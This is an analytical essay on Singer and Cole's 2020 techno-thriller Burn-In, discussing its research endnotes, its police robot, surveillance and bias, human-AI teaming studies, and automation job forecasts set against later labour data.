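# Burn-In (2020) by P. W. Singer and August Cole: a novel about police robots, automation and unrest in Washington

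## The novel, its authors and its endnotes

*Burn-In: A Novel of the Real Robotic Revolution* is a techno-thriller by two American national-security analysts, P. W. Singer and August Cole. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt published it on 26 May 2020. It follows Lara Keegan, an FBI agent assigned to field-test a small humanoid police robot in a near-future Washington, while somebody turns the city's dams, banks and drones against its people. The title is an engineering term for a long, continuous run of a new device to find its faults before anyone depends on it, which is what Keegan has to do with the robot. The book's most unusual feature is its close to thirty pages of endnotes, which tie the gadgets, attacks and trends in the plot to published sources.

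### The authors and useful fiction

Singer is a political scientist with a Harvard doctorate who works at New America, a Washington think tank, and teaches at Arizona State University. His nonfiction books are about private military companies, child soldiers, military robots, cybersecurity and the use of social media as a weapon. Cole covered the defence industry for the *Wall Street Journal* and later ran a project at the Atlantic Council, another think tank, that used stories and art to think about future wars. Their first novel together, *Ghost Fleet* (2015), is about a fictional war between the United States and China. Like *Burn-In*, it has research endnotes, and Pentagon leaders read it. The two now run a company, Useful Fiction, which writes stories of this kind for armed forces and businesses. Defense One (2026), a national-security news site, announced in February that they would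 write a monthly column.

Singer and Cole call a story built on documented research and written to inform decisions "useful fiction". Cole also calls it FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence", after intelligence agencies' abbreviations for their sources, such as HUMINT (human informants) and SIGINT (intercepted signals). On the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *The Future of Irregular Warfare* (2020), Cole said that the term began partly as a joke. Nobody laughed when he used it in presentations, so he kept it, and he and Singer began to work out rules.

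Under the rules of FICINT, a writer should show technology as it is and leave out the hopes of the people selling it. Cole's reason is that planners who believe the sales talk will trust a system too much, and an adversary may already be preparing to exploit that trust. The writer should also show an enemy who thinks, and keep what the Prussian theorist Clausewitz called fog and friction, meaning that people act on bad information and plans go wrong. *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, an article by Cole and Singer from autumn 2020, gives an example from *Burn-In*. An FBI agent's augmented-reality glasses draw on face-recognition cameras all over the city but connect badly with the Washington police's older equipment, because the two agencies have different budgets and buy their gear separately.

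Other rules tie the story to evidence. It must be set in the real world, no more than a generation or two ahead, and the writer must show the sources. Cole and Singer contrast this approach with the CIA's decision to consult Hollywood writers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those writers knew nothing about al-Qaeda and, according to Cole and Singer, produced ideas for films but little insight into what terrorists might do.

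The best-known rule is "no vaporware", after the industry's word for products that a company announces and never delivers. In Vercellone's interview with him, *Five 'burn-in' questions on 'the real robotic revolution'*, Singer allowed existing technologies, research projects already under way, cyberattacks that have happened somewhere in the world, and attacks that researchers have proved possible. He gave a stricter version in Task & Purpose's *Futurist P.W. Singer on military computing, the mind-blowing rise of AI*, an interview from the week of release: a technology has to be in use already or be a prototype that somebody plans to deploy.

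The difference matters because many research projects never reach a prototype. The looser wording also fits the book better, since the robot did not exist in 2020, although the technologies behind it did. Singer describes it as combining the software of Siri or Alexa with the hardware of military robots and Boston Dynamics machines, each somewhat more advanced.

### The story

The novel opens on a camp of armed military veterans on the lawn beside the US Capitol. Bebber, in *Burn-In*, a review by a US Navy officer, compares it to the Bonus Army, the veterans who marched on Washington in 1932. Keegan, a former Marine who handled robots in combat, narrowly stops a bombing at Union Station. The FBI then orders her to test TAMS, the Tactical Autonomous Mobility System. Her superiors are split over whether they want the trial to succeed, and she is unsure herself whether to train the machine or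 sink it, since it might one day take her job. At home her husband, Jared, has already lost his career as a lawyer to software. (Reviewers differ on the marriage. Liptak, in *The Real Robotic Revolution*, calls Jared an ex-husband, but he is plainly "her husband" in the chapter reprinted as The Daily Beast's *A Fact-Based Fantasy With Drones, Robots, and Rioting on the Washington Mall*, although the two have not spoken since their last fight.)

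Then the city's systems begin to fail. Hackers get into the dams on the upper Potomac and into the water and sewer networks, and a flood runs through the middle of Washington. Another hack crashes the cash machines. In the last third of the book, a senator named Jacobs is rousing a huge anti-automation rally at the Lincoln Memorial when air taxis and news drones stop responding to air-traffic control and start diving into the crowd. Sullivan (2020), in *SWJ Book Review*, explains that Keegan and TAMS trace the disasters to a conspiracy to recreate the biblical plagues. Ankersen, in *'In a Narrow Alley'*, identifies the chief attacker as Preston, who has suffered a terrible loss because of machines, blames their makers, and wants to destroy the network that runs both the machines and daily life. Keegan and TAMS catch him. The burn-in counts as a success, and Kirkus Reviews' *Burn-In* reports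 that many copies of the robot will follow. Rosenzweig (2020), in *The Ayabmuk World*, found the book's future grim and its ending more optimistic than a reader would expect.

The novel never states the year in which it is set. Singer told Task & Purpose that a recession, a war or a pandemic could speed up or stall a technology, and that a date can age badly, as it did for Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*. Readers have to work from hints, such as Keegan's memory of her parents listening to Nine Inch Nails. Liptak puts the story in the 2030s, while American University's *Book Review* puts it about 20 years ahead, which would be around 2040. The best evidence is *The Real Robotic Revolution*, Singer's introduction to an excerpt that Vice published. He places a machine like TAMS "approximately 10-15 years" away, which points to the first half of the 2030s. Leaving the date out is sensible for a novelist,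 but it makes the book's forecasts harder to check, since a prediction with no deadline can always come true later.

### How the endnotes work

Numbers in the text refer to notes at the back, arranged by chapter. The notes run to 27 pages by Singer's count and 28 according to a review for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They support what Singer calls over 300 real-world explanations and predictions "baked into the story". On the podcast he gave examples of the sources, such as a study behind a claim, the contract announcement for a sniper rifle, and a white paper for anyone who wants to know more. Liptak found that the notes were mostly links to technology news from the previous couple of years. For their research, Singer and Cole also read patent applications, interviewed AI scientists and people who had worked on Washington's water system, and made site visits, including one inside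 the White House.

In one scene a delivery drone passes overhead. The text names no company, but the description follows a drone that Amazon had designed, down to the number of rotors, and the endnote cites Amazon's patent. Singer told Vercellone that he and Cole had not invented the drone.

The other example is note 12 to chapter 2, on page 394. According to Sullivan, it gives background and references on the contested definitions of artificial intelligence, including those of the US Department of Defense. A thriller could easily have skipped this disagreement among specialists over its central term. The note doesn't support a gadget or make a forecast, so it is as useful now as it was in 2020.

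The patent note is more open to doubt, as Singer admitted. He said that in five or ten years Amazon might change its plan, and the drone might have a different number of rotors from the one in the patent. That is fair, but it understates the problem. A patent shows that a company has worked out a design and wants to stop others from copying it, and companies patent many things they never build. Even if Amazon builds this drone, the patent doesn't show whether it will be cheap and reliable enough to become common, or whether regulators will let it fly over Washington, which has some of the most restricted airspace in the country. The novel depends on all of this, because the attack on the rally works only if the skies are crowded.

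The rest of the notes have the same gap. Singer says that every cyberattack in the book has either already happened or been demonstrated by a hacker at DEF CON, the annual hacking convention. Even if he is right in every case, a demonstration proves only that a weakness exists in a particular system. In the plot, one conspiracy has to exploit weaknesses in dams, sewers, banks and aircraft, in the same city and in quick succession, before anyone closes them. Evidence that each attack is possible does not show that all of them could happen together. If a story depends on five independent developments, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all five happen is about one in three.

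The endnotes give even less support for the novel's social effects. A source can establish that software reads contracts, but not that lawyers like Jared will lose their careers and then join a mass movement against machines. Those steps rest on Singer and Cole's judgement about economics and politics, so they warrant less confidence than the drone, which is backed by a patent. Rosenzweig, a former homeland-security official who admired the book, made roughly this distinction. He thought Singer and Cole were right about the direction of change but expected it to happen faster than he did.

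Cole and Singer write that every mention of AI and robotics in the book "has a citation", but not every piece of technology has a note each time it appears. The flood chapter, which Vice printed with the note numbers left in, has five notes. They follow sentences about the original plan of the city, the buried course of Tiber Creek, the highway tunnels near Capitol Hill, a Marine Corps maxim about heading towards chaos, and the valves that link the Metro's air vents to the storm drains. There is no note when the robot detects a woman trapped in a flooded station and walks in underwater to bring her out. Cole and Singer may well document those abilities elsewhere in the book. In this chapter, though, the research supports the descriptions of the streets and plumbing, and the most futuristic event depends on the trust that those descriptions create.

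Cole acknowledged this use of the notes on the podcast, saying they tie the story to real trends so that a reader "just doesn't go 'this is crazy.'" The notes meet that modest aim. They also serve as a reading list and let a sceptic separate what the authors found from what they invented, which few thrillers allow. The publicity overstates what the notes offer. The book's website advertises "over 300 factual explanations and predictions", as though the two were the same sort of thing. By 2026 Singer was describing stories of this kind in a way that better fits the evidence, telling Defense One that they "are not predictions" and are tools for better thinking.

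### Publication during the pandemic

Singer and Cole delivered the final manuscript in the autumn of 2019, before the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT. Singer told Vercellone that about nine months between delivery and sale is normal in publishing, but Howard and Minter (2021), in *How Robotics Shape Politics*, say that the publisher had planned to release the book in March 2020 before COVID-19 shut the warehouse and the bookshops. While they waited, Singer and Cole used the Twitter hashtag "#BurnInbookmoment" to post real events that resembled scenes from the book.

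The book contains no pandemic, but Singer and Cole soon connected it to one. They argued on their website that the virus had drastically accelerated trends already in the novel, with robots policing curfews and much of the population suddenly working from home. Howard and Minter agreed that it had sped up many of the problems the book describes. Singer's favourite example was telemedicine, which within a couple of months of the virus had reached the point the industry had expected to reach in ten years. This is a good example of a real technology spreading fast, but an awkward one for the endnotes, because a writer in 2019 could cite the remote-consultation tools but no source could have mentioned the virus that determined how quickly people adopted them.

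## The police robot: partnership, trust and surveillance

Robot stories have mostly followed *R.U.R.*, the 1920s play that gave us the word "robot" and ended in an uprising of mechanical servants. Singer thinks this plot has done harm outside fiction. He told Task & Purpose that it has coloured debates about "killer robots" at the Pentagon and the United Nations, while the change under way is an industrial revolution, with winners and losers among people, organisations and countries. He contrasts it with the age of steam, when a farmer who left the land for an assembly line swapped a shovel for a hammer. AI and robots increasingly do the work on their own, so people have to decide which parts of a job to hand over.

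*Duke Law's Kristen Casey reviews* quotes Singer's summary of the novel's "core theme", that the transformation is coming and the best way to weather it is to find "the optimal human-machine partnerships". The reasoning is that machines and people are good at different things and nobody is going to stop the technology, so the useful work is to divide tasks well and train people for their share. Cole told the Irregular Warfare Podcast that the core of the book was the relationship between a human and a machine and its effect on that human's other relationships, which he and Singer thought about every day they worked on it.

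The opening chapters make the best case for partnership. In *Control*, the version Singer and Cole (2022) published for French readers, a detector at Union Station picks up explosive vapour, though 43 per cent of such alarms are false. The sensors cannot see into the bomber's shielded bag, and Keegan finds him by eye. The man stays silent under questioning until a flat voice from the dark end of the room recites his name, his Alabama address and a suspicious cryptocurrency deposit in a relative's gambling account. Keegan could not have searched those financial records from her chair. When she turns on the lights, the man sees that the speaker is a robot and panics so violently that the handcuffs cut his wrists. An FBI behavioural scientist points out that such extreme fear is itself a clue. Keegan is still furious that the machine broke up her interrogation and that nobody had warned her,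 but the deputy director replies that the surprise was the experiment.

### A tool with a face

TAMS stands about five feet tall, a few inches shorter than Keegan. It has a grey ceramic skin, rubbery black fingers, eyes the size of dollar coins and no mouth. Its hips and knees swivel in any direction and its legs telescope. It can hear voices through walls, detect chemical signs of fear and work for thirty minutes under ten metres of water. Two government research agencies began the project for the military, which never bought the robot. Supporters on a congressional budget committee kept the project going, and the FBI is trying the robot in Washington and eleven other offices. Keegan would have given it four legs, because the best robots she used in the Marines could lose a leg and keep moving.

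The American University review describes TAMS as a blank slate that learns from Keegan and the situations they encounter. It can use a face seen in the street to find a person's criminal record, contacts and music playlist. Cole said that Keegan's relationship with the robot changes as it gains access to more data, which stories about machines rarely show. This is one of the book's better ideas. A human partner's abilities grow slowly enough for colleagues to keep up, but TAMS can change overnight if somebody connects it to another database, and Keegan must then decide again what to trust it with.

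Singer insists that the robot is a tool, like a car or a toaster, and that the book never calls it a character. Keegan tries to see it that way too, but she keeps lapsing. She tells herself not to be like the soldiers who gave destroyed robots a funeral, or ran out under machine-gun fire to rescue a vehicle stuck in the mud. Singer says both things happened in Iraq and Afghanistan. In the flood chapter that he introduced for Vice, it occurs to her that losing TAMS in the water would solve her problem with the trial. She sends it in because otherwise she would have to attempt the rescue herself. When it comes out, streaming water and cut off from its network, she calls it "hero", a National Guard sergeant salutes, and a crowd of hundreds applauds.

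Readers behave much like the crowd. Liptak could not help imagining that TAMS was sentient, and compared this to his attachment to his robot vacuum cleaner, Rosie. Modern War Institute's *P.W. Singer and August Cole, Burn-In* ends with the thought that "love is a woman and her robot". Ankersen describes how Keegan herself moves from hostility to resignation to appreciation, and Casey wonders how she is meant to feel once TAMS forms a bond with her daughter. Singer replies that people can't help themselves. That is true, but he and Cole chose to give the robot a name, a face and a speaking part. A police force that bought such a machine would also be choosing those human features, and its officers might forgive the robot mistakes that they would not forgive in an ordinary appliance.

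### The arrest in the restaurant

In *An A.I. Revolution Transforms America*, Singer and Cole show the partnership at work during a robbery. TAMS stands at the counter of Ben's, a Washington diner, holding out two $40 bills. The man serving, whose staff T-shirt is too tight for him, asks whether the robot has a credit number. TAMS ignores the question and tells him that the notes are legal tender. When he gives in and asks for them, TAMS drops them on the floor, as Keegan has told it to. The man twice orders it to pick them up, but it does not move. When he leans across the counter to reach them himself, Keegan springs from a corner table, drags him over it and pins him with her shin across his throat.

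TAMS then reports that its microphones have picked up four more people in the storage area. Keegan orders it to hold the man until the police arrive and to read him his rights. She puts the robot's hands around his wrists, its fingers lock, and it begins to recite in a voice blended from recordings of Supreme Court hearings. In the back she finds a waitress, a cook, the injured owner and a young man with a revolver. The robot's count was correct, but it did not show that one of them was armed. The young man fires twice. The prisoner struggles to get down out of the line of fire while TAMS holds him in place and reads aloud from a Wikipedia summary of a 2010 case on the right to silence.

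The trap and the blunder both happen because TAMS does exactly what Keegan tells it. A human officer told to drop the money and stand still might have flinched, or bent down out of habit when the man shouted. TAMS follows only Keegan's instruction, and the robber can't read its intentions. Once the shooting starts, the same obedience endangers a man in custody. Keegan's order applied until the police arrived, with no exceptions. She never said "unless somebody opens fire", because a human partner would know that a prisoner's life matters more than finishing the caution.

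The flood rescue goes better, partly because of how Keegan words the order. She tells TAMS to reach whoever is trapped and lead them out, which specifies the result but leaves the method open. TAMS finishes the job even after the network drops. Anyone working with such a machine would have to learn to give orders like this, and to foresee what could go wrong before speaking.

The restaurant scene also shows flaws in human judgement. Keegan knows that she could hang back and wait for the city police, and TAMS would have waited if she had told it to. She chases the gunman anyway, on the principle that nobody shoots at a federal agent and simply runs away, and within moments he is on a roof, aiming down at her.

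### Vizglasses and the watched city

Keegan's vizglasses project data straight into her eyes. At Union Station they show 3,740 people inside, the positions of other police, and red labels on anyone the face-recognition system can name. Coloured lines join people whom the records connect, including two women on opposite sides of the hall who don't know they are suspects in the same tax fraud. Another window tints bodies and bags by material and temperature. All this gives Keegan "that same deep ache in the absolute center of her skull" (p. 18, quoted by Ankersen), which she remembers from patrols with the Marines. She pushes the glasses up, and later takes them off to approach the bomber.

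Cole concluded from scenes like this that machines will have to choose what information a person should be looking at, and that the person needs enough experience to decide when a system isn't helping and ignore it. The novel presents people as most useful when data is missing: "Gaps in information are an opportunity to be creative" (p. 97). The Cipher Brief's *Burn-In Gives Us a Glimpse of the Near Future* quotes a speech claiming that uncertainty gives people a kind of conviction that would never satisfy a machine. This idea is attractive but needs a limit, because missing information can also lead an armed officer to make a confident guess that hurts somebody.

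Companies and ordinary people conduct surveillance as well as the police. Delivery drones gather data along their routes for sale, so Keegan will not use her siren for fear that a drone will alert paying subscribers to the FBI's presence. Federal privacy rules stop her glasses from identifying everyone in the station, though some companies are allowed to do so. Students collect data on one another for pocket money, and fashionable ones wear face paint designed to confuse cameras. Singer said on the podcast that once a system has matched a face to a name, and the name to everything that person has bought or posted, it can compare the person with similar people, predict what they will do and try to influence it.

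Some of this technology is already in use. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that US immigration officers had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people from a photograph taken on the spot. That December, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, although the Associated Press reported that staff review the matches later and officers on the street do not see them. The European Union's AI Act has barred police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions that include the threat of a terrorist attack. Keegan could therefore probably still have scanned the station in an EU country whose law provided for it.

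### The argument about race

Howard and Minter noted that within months of the book's planned release the national conversation had turned to racial injustice, and that the novel does not touch on racism. Singer, however, had said in Washingtonian's *These Wonks Study the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the Union Station scene teaches readers about algorithmic bias, meaning a skewed result that nobody programmed. His example was loan software that screened out African Americans.

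The scene supports him only in part, because the prejudice in it comes from people, not the software. Keegan notices a bearded man in a black tunic and prayer cap, gripping his suitcase. The face-recognition search finds nothing, and her supervisor orders her to leave him alone, but she knocks him down with an electric baton. Afterwards the supervisor tells her she can't write in a report that she picked the man out because he was Muslim. She answers that she picked him because he wasn't, since no imam dressed that way would wear a gold ring. The software missed him because it had no record of him, and it would have missed anyone else without a record.

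The scene contains a real example of bias, though Singer and Cole do little with it. The glasses can identify only people who have already had contact with a police agency, so a student once convicted of urinating in public gets a red label and the bomber gets none. If police have stopped one group more often than another, the labels will reproduce the difference. Readers who already know about algorithmic bias will see this, but others would not learn it from the scene. The more obvious lesson is that a hunch about a man in religious dress was right, which is an unfortunate lesson for a book about policing.

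The glasses also seem to correctly identify everyone they label at Union Station, so the scene leaves out false matches, the failure that worried researchers most in 2020. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in December 2019 that many face-recognition algorithms wrongly matched pairs of Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces, though the gap varied widely between algorithms.

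### Who answers for the machine

Singer told Task & Purpose that intelligent machines raise three kinds of legal and ethical questions that older tools did not. "Machine permissibility" concerns what a robot may do on its own, such as what data it may collect, where it may go and whom it may kill. "Machine accountability" concerns who owns the data and who is responsible when something goes wrong. His examples were fatal Tesla crashes and a military system that recommends routes by expected casualties, which he called "a court-martial waiting to happen". "Machine rights" concerns what people may do to a robot and whether it may defend itself. According to Singer, the US Air Force holds that an unmanned aircraft may fire back at a radar that has only targeted it.

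The word "rights" is misleading here, because an air force that lets its drones shoot back is protecting its own property and missions. But the practical question is real, since a gunman in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot Roscoe, a four-legged state police robot, in March 2024.

Accountability is the hardest of these questions, and Rosenzweig finds the book most disturbing on this point. He cites Plato's *Republic*, in which Glaucon describes the ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible, and argues that nobody would stay just if they could do wrong without fear of punishment. Rosenzweig thinks the technology in *Burn-In* gives everyone some of the ring's power. It frees people from answering for their own actions or those of their robots, even though, as he admits, nearly everything they do is on record. He expects this freedom to bring out the worse side of human nature.

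The comparison doesn't fit Keegan well. Video of the arrest she makes spreads at once and her supervisor wants an explanation the same day, so constant recording makes her more accountable than a detective of the past. It better fits people further from the scene, such as the programmers, the officials who bought the system and the committee that kept TAMS alive. If the prisoner in the diner had been shot, the inquiry would have started with Keegan's order and might well have stopped there.

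One character in the novel does hold a programmer responsible. A man whose wife and son died under a Washington Metro train visits J. P. Preston, the Princeton professor who wrote the automation software and gave it away free, and beats him to death with a cane. (Ankersen gives the killer's name as Preston, but in the novel Preston is the victim.) The killer reasons that code caused the deaths and that a person wrote the code. Ankersen finds some truth in this, since he thinks the people harmed by machines in the book are really victims of human agency. But the killer assumes that whoever caused the deaths is guilty, without asking whether Preston was careless or who decided to run trains on his software.

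### Do human–machine teams work?

Schake (2020), in *Bowling Alone with Robots*, thought the book showed "to great advantage" how AI could work with a human who understands context, but she objected that the trust such teams need is "nowhere in evidence" in the society around them. Keegan's only friends are people she served with, and in Schake's view she isn't even a good partner for a human. Knake, in *With “Burn-In,” Cole and Singer Show Us the Robotic Future*, similarly complained that the partnership works out for Keegan but the book has little to offer anyone else.

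The American University review presents TAMS as a counterpoint to the general distrust, a model of machines working with people instead of replacing them. That may be enough for two partners, but policing also needs public consent. Sullivan, a retired Los Angeles sheriff's lieutenant, points out that police depend on the consent of the communities they serve. In the novel, the veterans camped beside the Capitol won't even let police onto the grass, and one round of applause after a flood isn't enough to restore trust.

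Research on teams of humans and AI is less encouraging than the novel. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Teams tended to do better than their stronger member alone when that was the human, and worse when it was the AI.

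In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 doctors, those who could consult GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent on diagnostic cases, against 74 per cent for those using ordinary references. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of the benefit. A 2025 study of 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble was more encouraging. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that one person with AI developed product ideas about as well as two people without it. They did not test the AI alone, so the study doesn't show whether the human improved on it.

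Keegan's work consists mostly of decisions, the kind of task where human-machine combinations did worst. Singer and Cole could fairly answer that a burn-in is meant to teach her the machine's faults, and gives her much longer to learn them than a volunteer gets in an experiment. It is reasonable to hope that the extra time would help, but these studies don't test whether it does.

Police forces already use a simpler version of this partnership, in which software suggests a match for a face and a detective is supposed to check it. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after face-recognition matches, and that some departments had made arrests without any independent evidence. Detroit had agreed in 2024 that its police would no longer arrest anyone on a match alone, to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, a Black man its officers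 had arrested on a false match. The detectives in these cases needed to be as wary of a match as Keegan is when her glasses find nothing.

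## Lost jobs, political anger and attacks on the city's systems

Keegan fears that she is training her replacement, as her husband Jared did. He was a regulatory lawyer with a Yale degree. According to Schake, he helped to train the AI at his law firm, and Casey recounts that the firm then replaced 80 per cent of its junior staff with software. He now spends twelve hours a day on the couch in a virtual-reality headset, talking to a lonely retiree 3,000 miles away, while an AI system rewards him for being positive. Keegan reflects that automation "had always seemed a problem just for truck drivers or factory workers". Trial lawyers have lost their jobs too, because software predicts each side's chances and the two sides settle. Keegan's uncle had a good job maintaining robots until other robots took it over.

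Singer told Vercellone that he and Cole chose a lawyer because most people picture a factory worker or a truck driver when they think of automation. A lawyer also has more to lose. Schake counts the loss of standing among the hardest parts of technological change, and Jared has lost his standing as well as his salary.

### From the couch to the streets

Howard and Minter explain that the online algorithms in the novel are meant only to hold people's attention, but outrage and fear hold it well, so users drift towards the extremes without any help from a foreign enemy. In Liptak's account, politicians and internet commentary draw Jared towards right-wing and fiercely anti-technology views. Groups that used to have nothing in common form a coalition against AI, and some of its members plan terrorism. Once the disasters begin, people from across the political divide take to the streets. Bebber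 notes that they have no idea what to do about technology except rage at it, which makes them easy to manipulate.

The novel gives a believable account of how a protest movement might grow, but it explains the terrorism less well. Jared, who goes through all the earlier steps, is not the one who attacks Washington. The chief attacker hates machines because his wife and son died under a Metro train, a grievance he could have had even in a city with full employment.

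### Where the job forecasts came from

Singer and Cole collected around 13 forecasts of which jobs machines would take, from consulting firms and bodies such as the World Bank, to draw on what Singer called "the wisdom of the crowd". He believed they were the first to do this, though Erin Winick had published a similar table in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2018. Singer said in a May 2020 talk that the forecasts ranged from 9 to 47 per cent of current occupations within two decades, and that even 9 per cent would be "a really big deal", according to *AI may present a different kind of revolution* in ASU News.

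The higher figure comes from Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about, giving an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do every task in it, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then described 702 occupations using nine ratings from a US government database, all for things they thought would be hard to automate. The ratings covered dexterity, cramped workspaces, originality, the fine arts, and social skills such as persuasion and caring for people. They used the 70 labelled occupations to fit a statistical model relating the ratings to the labels. The model gave every occupation a score, f, and converted it into a probability that the occupation could be automated with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a score of zero meant even odds.

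Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7. In 2010, 47 per cent of American workers, or about 65 million people, worked in these occupations. The figure is a count of those workers, and they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Frey and Osborne put the timing at "perhaps a decade or two".

To check the model, the researchers trained it on half the labels and tested it on the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it gave the first a higher chance of automation about nine times in ten. That is a good result, but it measures agreement with the researchers' opinions, which nobody could yet check. The model's estimates also contradicted some of those opinions. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that the researchers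 thought machines could not replace restaurant servers, but the model gave servers a 94 per cent chance of automation.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, started from Frey and Osborne's scores and estimated that 9 per cent of jobs in the United States were at high risk. Frey and Osborne had assumed that everyone in an occupation does the same work. Arntz and her colleagues used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, worked out which tasks went with a high Frey and Osborne score, and then scored each worker individually. Many people in occupations rated high-risk dropped out of the high-risk group because they spent part of their time on things machines did badly, such as dealing with others face to face.

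Both ends of Singer's range are therefore based on the same 70 labels. Other forecasts from those years, for Finland, Germany and Europe as a whole, applied Frey and Osborne's scores to a different mix of jobs. Pooling forecasts helps when their errors are independent, but if the labels were wrong, all of these forecasts would be too.

Frey and Osborne contradict the novel on Jared's profession. They gave lawyers a 3.5 per cent chance of automation and paralegals 94 per cent, and expected legal-research software to help lawyers in the medium term. They also gave developers of application software only 4.2 per cent, though software development is now a standard example of work exposed to AI. Singer and Cole may have predicted automation better by choosing a character who made a good story than they would have by following the best-known forecast.

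### Young workers and lawyers in 2026

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees through June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. Employment at the firms studied had grown by about 6 per cent since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

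People aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones, leaving the exposed group 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people, while employment held steady or grew where it mostly helps people do them. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The two groups of occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys.

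The French evidence is similar. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed some 7,000 French firms for the same bank and found that they expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Company announcements are less reliable. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) warned that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

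Jared fits part of this pattern. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found the declines among young people whose work relies on knowledge that is already written down, and a junior lawyer who reads contracts does a lot of that work. But the gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, whereas Jared's firm dismissed the staff it had. A firm that followed the real pattern would have kept him and turned away the next year's graduates, who would not have lost a career and so would not have his reason to be angry.

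Even that had not happened to American lawyers by early 2025. The National Association for Law Placement found that 93.4 per cent of 2024 law graduates had jobs ten months after graduating, the highest share it had recorded. The count dates from March 2025, too early to reflect the models released since, but it fits Frey and Osborne's view of lawyers much better than the novel's.

### The missing policy response

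Schake thinks policy will determine how AI affects people's working lives. She also expects new occupations to appear, as they did after earlier industrial revolutions. One of her examples is Uber, which made London cab drivers' knowledge of the streets worthless but led to fast restaurant delivery. It is an odd choice, since a delivery rider is a gig worker much like Jared. She is more convincing when she concedes that the transition is the hard part, because wages tend to take more than a working lifetime to catch up with productivity. The overall job figures so far support her optimism, although those for 22-year-olds support her worry about the transition.

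She also objects that the novel contains no churches, mayors, community leaders or investigative journalists, on the side of good or evil. The history behind the veterans' camp supports her. *The Other March on D.C* (Roll Call, 2005) reports that about 45,000 First World War veterans came to Washington in the summer of 1932 to demand a bonus the government had promised them. They set up camps across the city, with daily parades, stump speeches, boxing matches and songs. According to *How World War I veterans invented the March on Washington* (Waging Nonviolence, 2022), the main camp was not segregated, and about 20,000 veterans were still in the city when the authorities evicted them that July. Congress paid the bonus in 1936.

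These men were desperate and had military training, but they mostly organised, campaigned and waited for a vote. If Schake is right about the book, Singer and Cole borrowed the camp but left out its civic life.

Knake looked for a policy response in the novel and found very little. The family that owns Ben's, a diner, has added table service to create jobs, which Knake calls "charity jobs". The president vaguely promises a basic income. Even after the city's systems fail, nobody seriously reconsiders the place of technology or the right to work.

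Singer generally answers such complaints by saying that he and Cole wrote a warning and hope that parts of it never come true. Knake could accept this and still want more, because a warning is more useful if it includes something that might have worked. Preparation in the real world has not moved much faster. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced that sixteen Nobel laureates had joined "We Must Act Now", a call to prepare for AI's economic effects.

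### Unrest in Washington and the backlash against AI

Within weeks of publication, Singer told Hayes, in the *Baltimore Post-Examiner*'s *Author Says AI May Be Edging World Closer to a Dystopian Future* (2020), that scenes from the novel had come true, including a militarised fence around the White House, exactly where the novel put one, and a riot at the Lincoln Memorial. The fence was real, but "riot" is too strong for the memorial, where vandals left graffiti and National Guard troops later lined the steps in front of peaceful protesters. More importantly, although Singer and Cole had foreseen the setting, the protests had nothing to do with automation. The crowds had come out because a Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd.

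The attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 fits the middle of their chain better, since it involved online outrage, politicians who exploited it and a crowd that included many veterans. But it began with a false claim about an election, so people evidently don't need to lose their jobs to machines to become this angry.

Singer also counted the automation that came with the pandemic as a successful prediction, citing robots that delivered groceries in Washington and drones that carried coronavirus samples. Both did arrive, but the no-vaporware rule had limited him to technologies that were already close, so this is modest evidence of foresight. Some didn't last. Amazon, for example, stopped field tests of its own pavement robot, Scout, in October 2022. The mass unemployment that the novel attributes to these machines did not follow, and in January 2023 the US unemployment rate was 3.4 per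 cent, the lowest since 1969.

On the Irregular Warfare Podcast in August 2020, Cole forecast that by 2025 America would have a weaker social contract, far more remote and gig work, and policy that had not caught up. He was right about policy, as Congress had passed no general law on AI by the end of 2025. He was also right about remote work if the comparison is with 2019. The economists Barrero, Bloom and Davis estimate that Americans worked about a quarter of their paid days from home in 2025, against about 7 per cent before the pandemic.

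Gig work grew much less than Cole expected, at least as a main job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that independent contractors made up 7.4 per cent of workers in 2023, up from 6.9 per cent in 2017, although its count leaves out people who do gigs on the side. The social contract is too vague to measure, but trust in the federal government is a rough substitute. In Pew Research Center's surveys, that trust was already low when Cole spoke, at about 20 per cent, and was 17 per cent in 2025.

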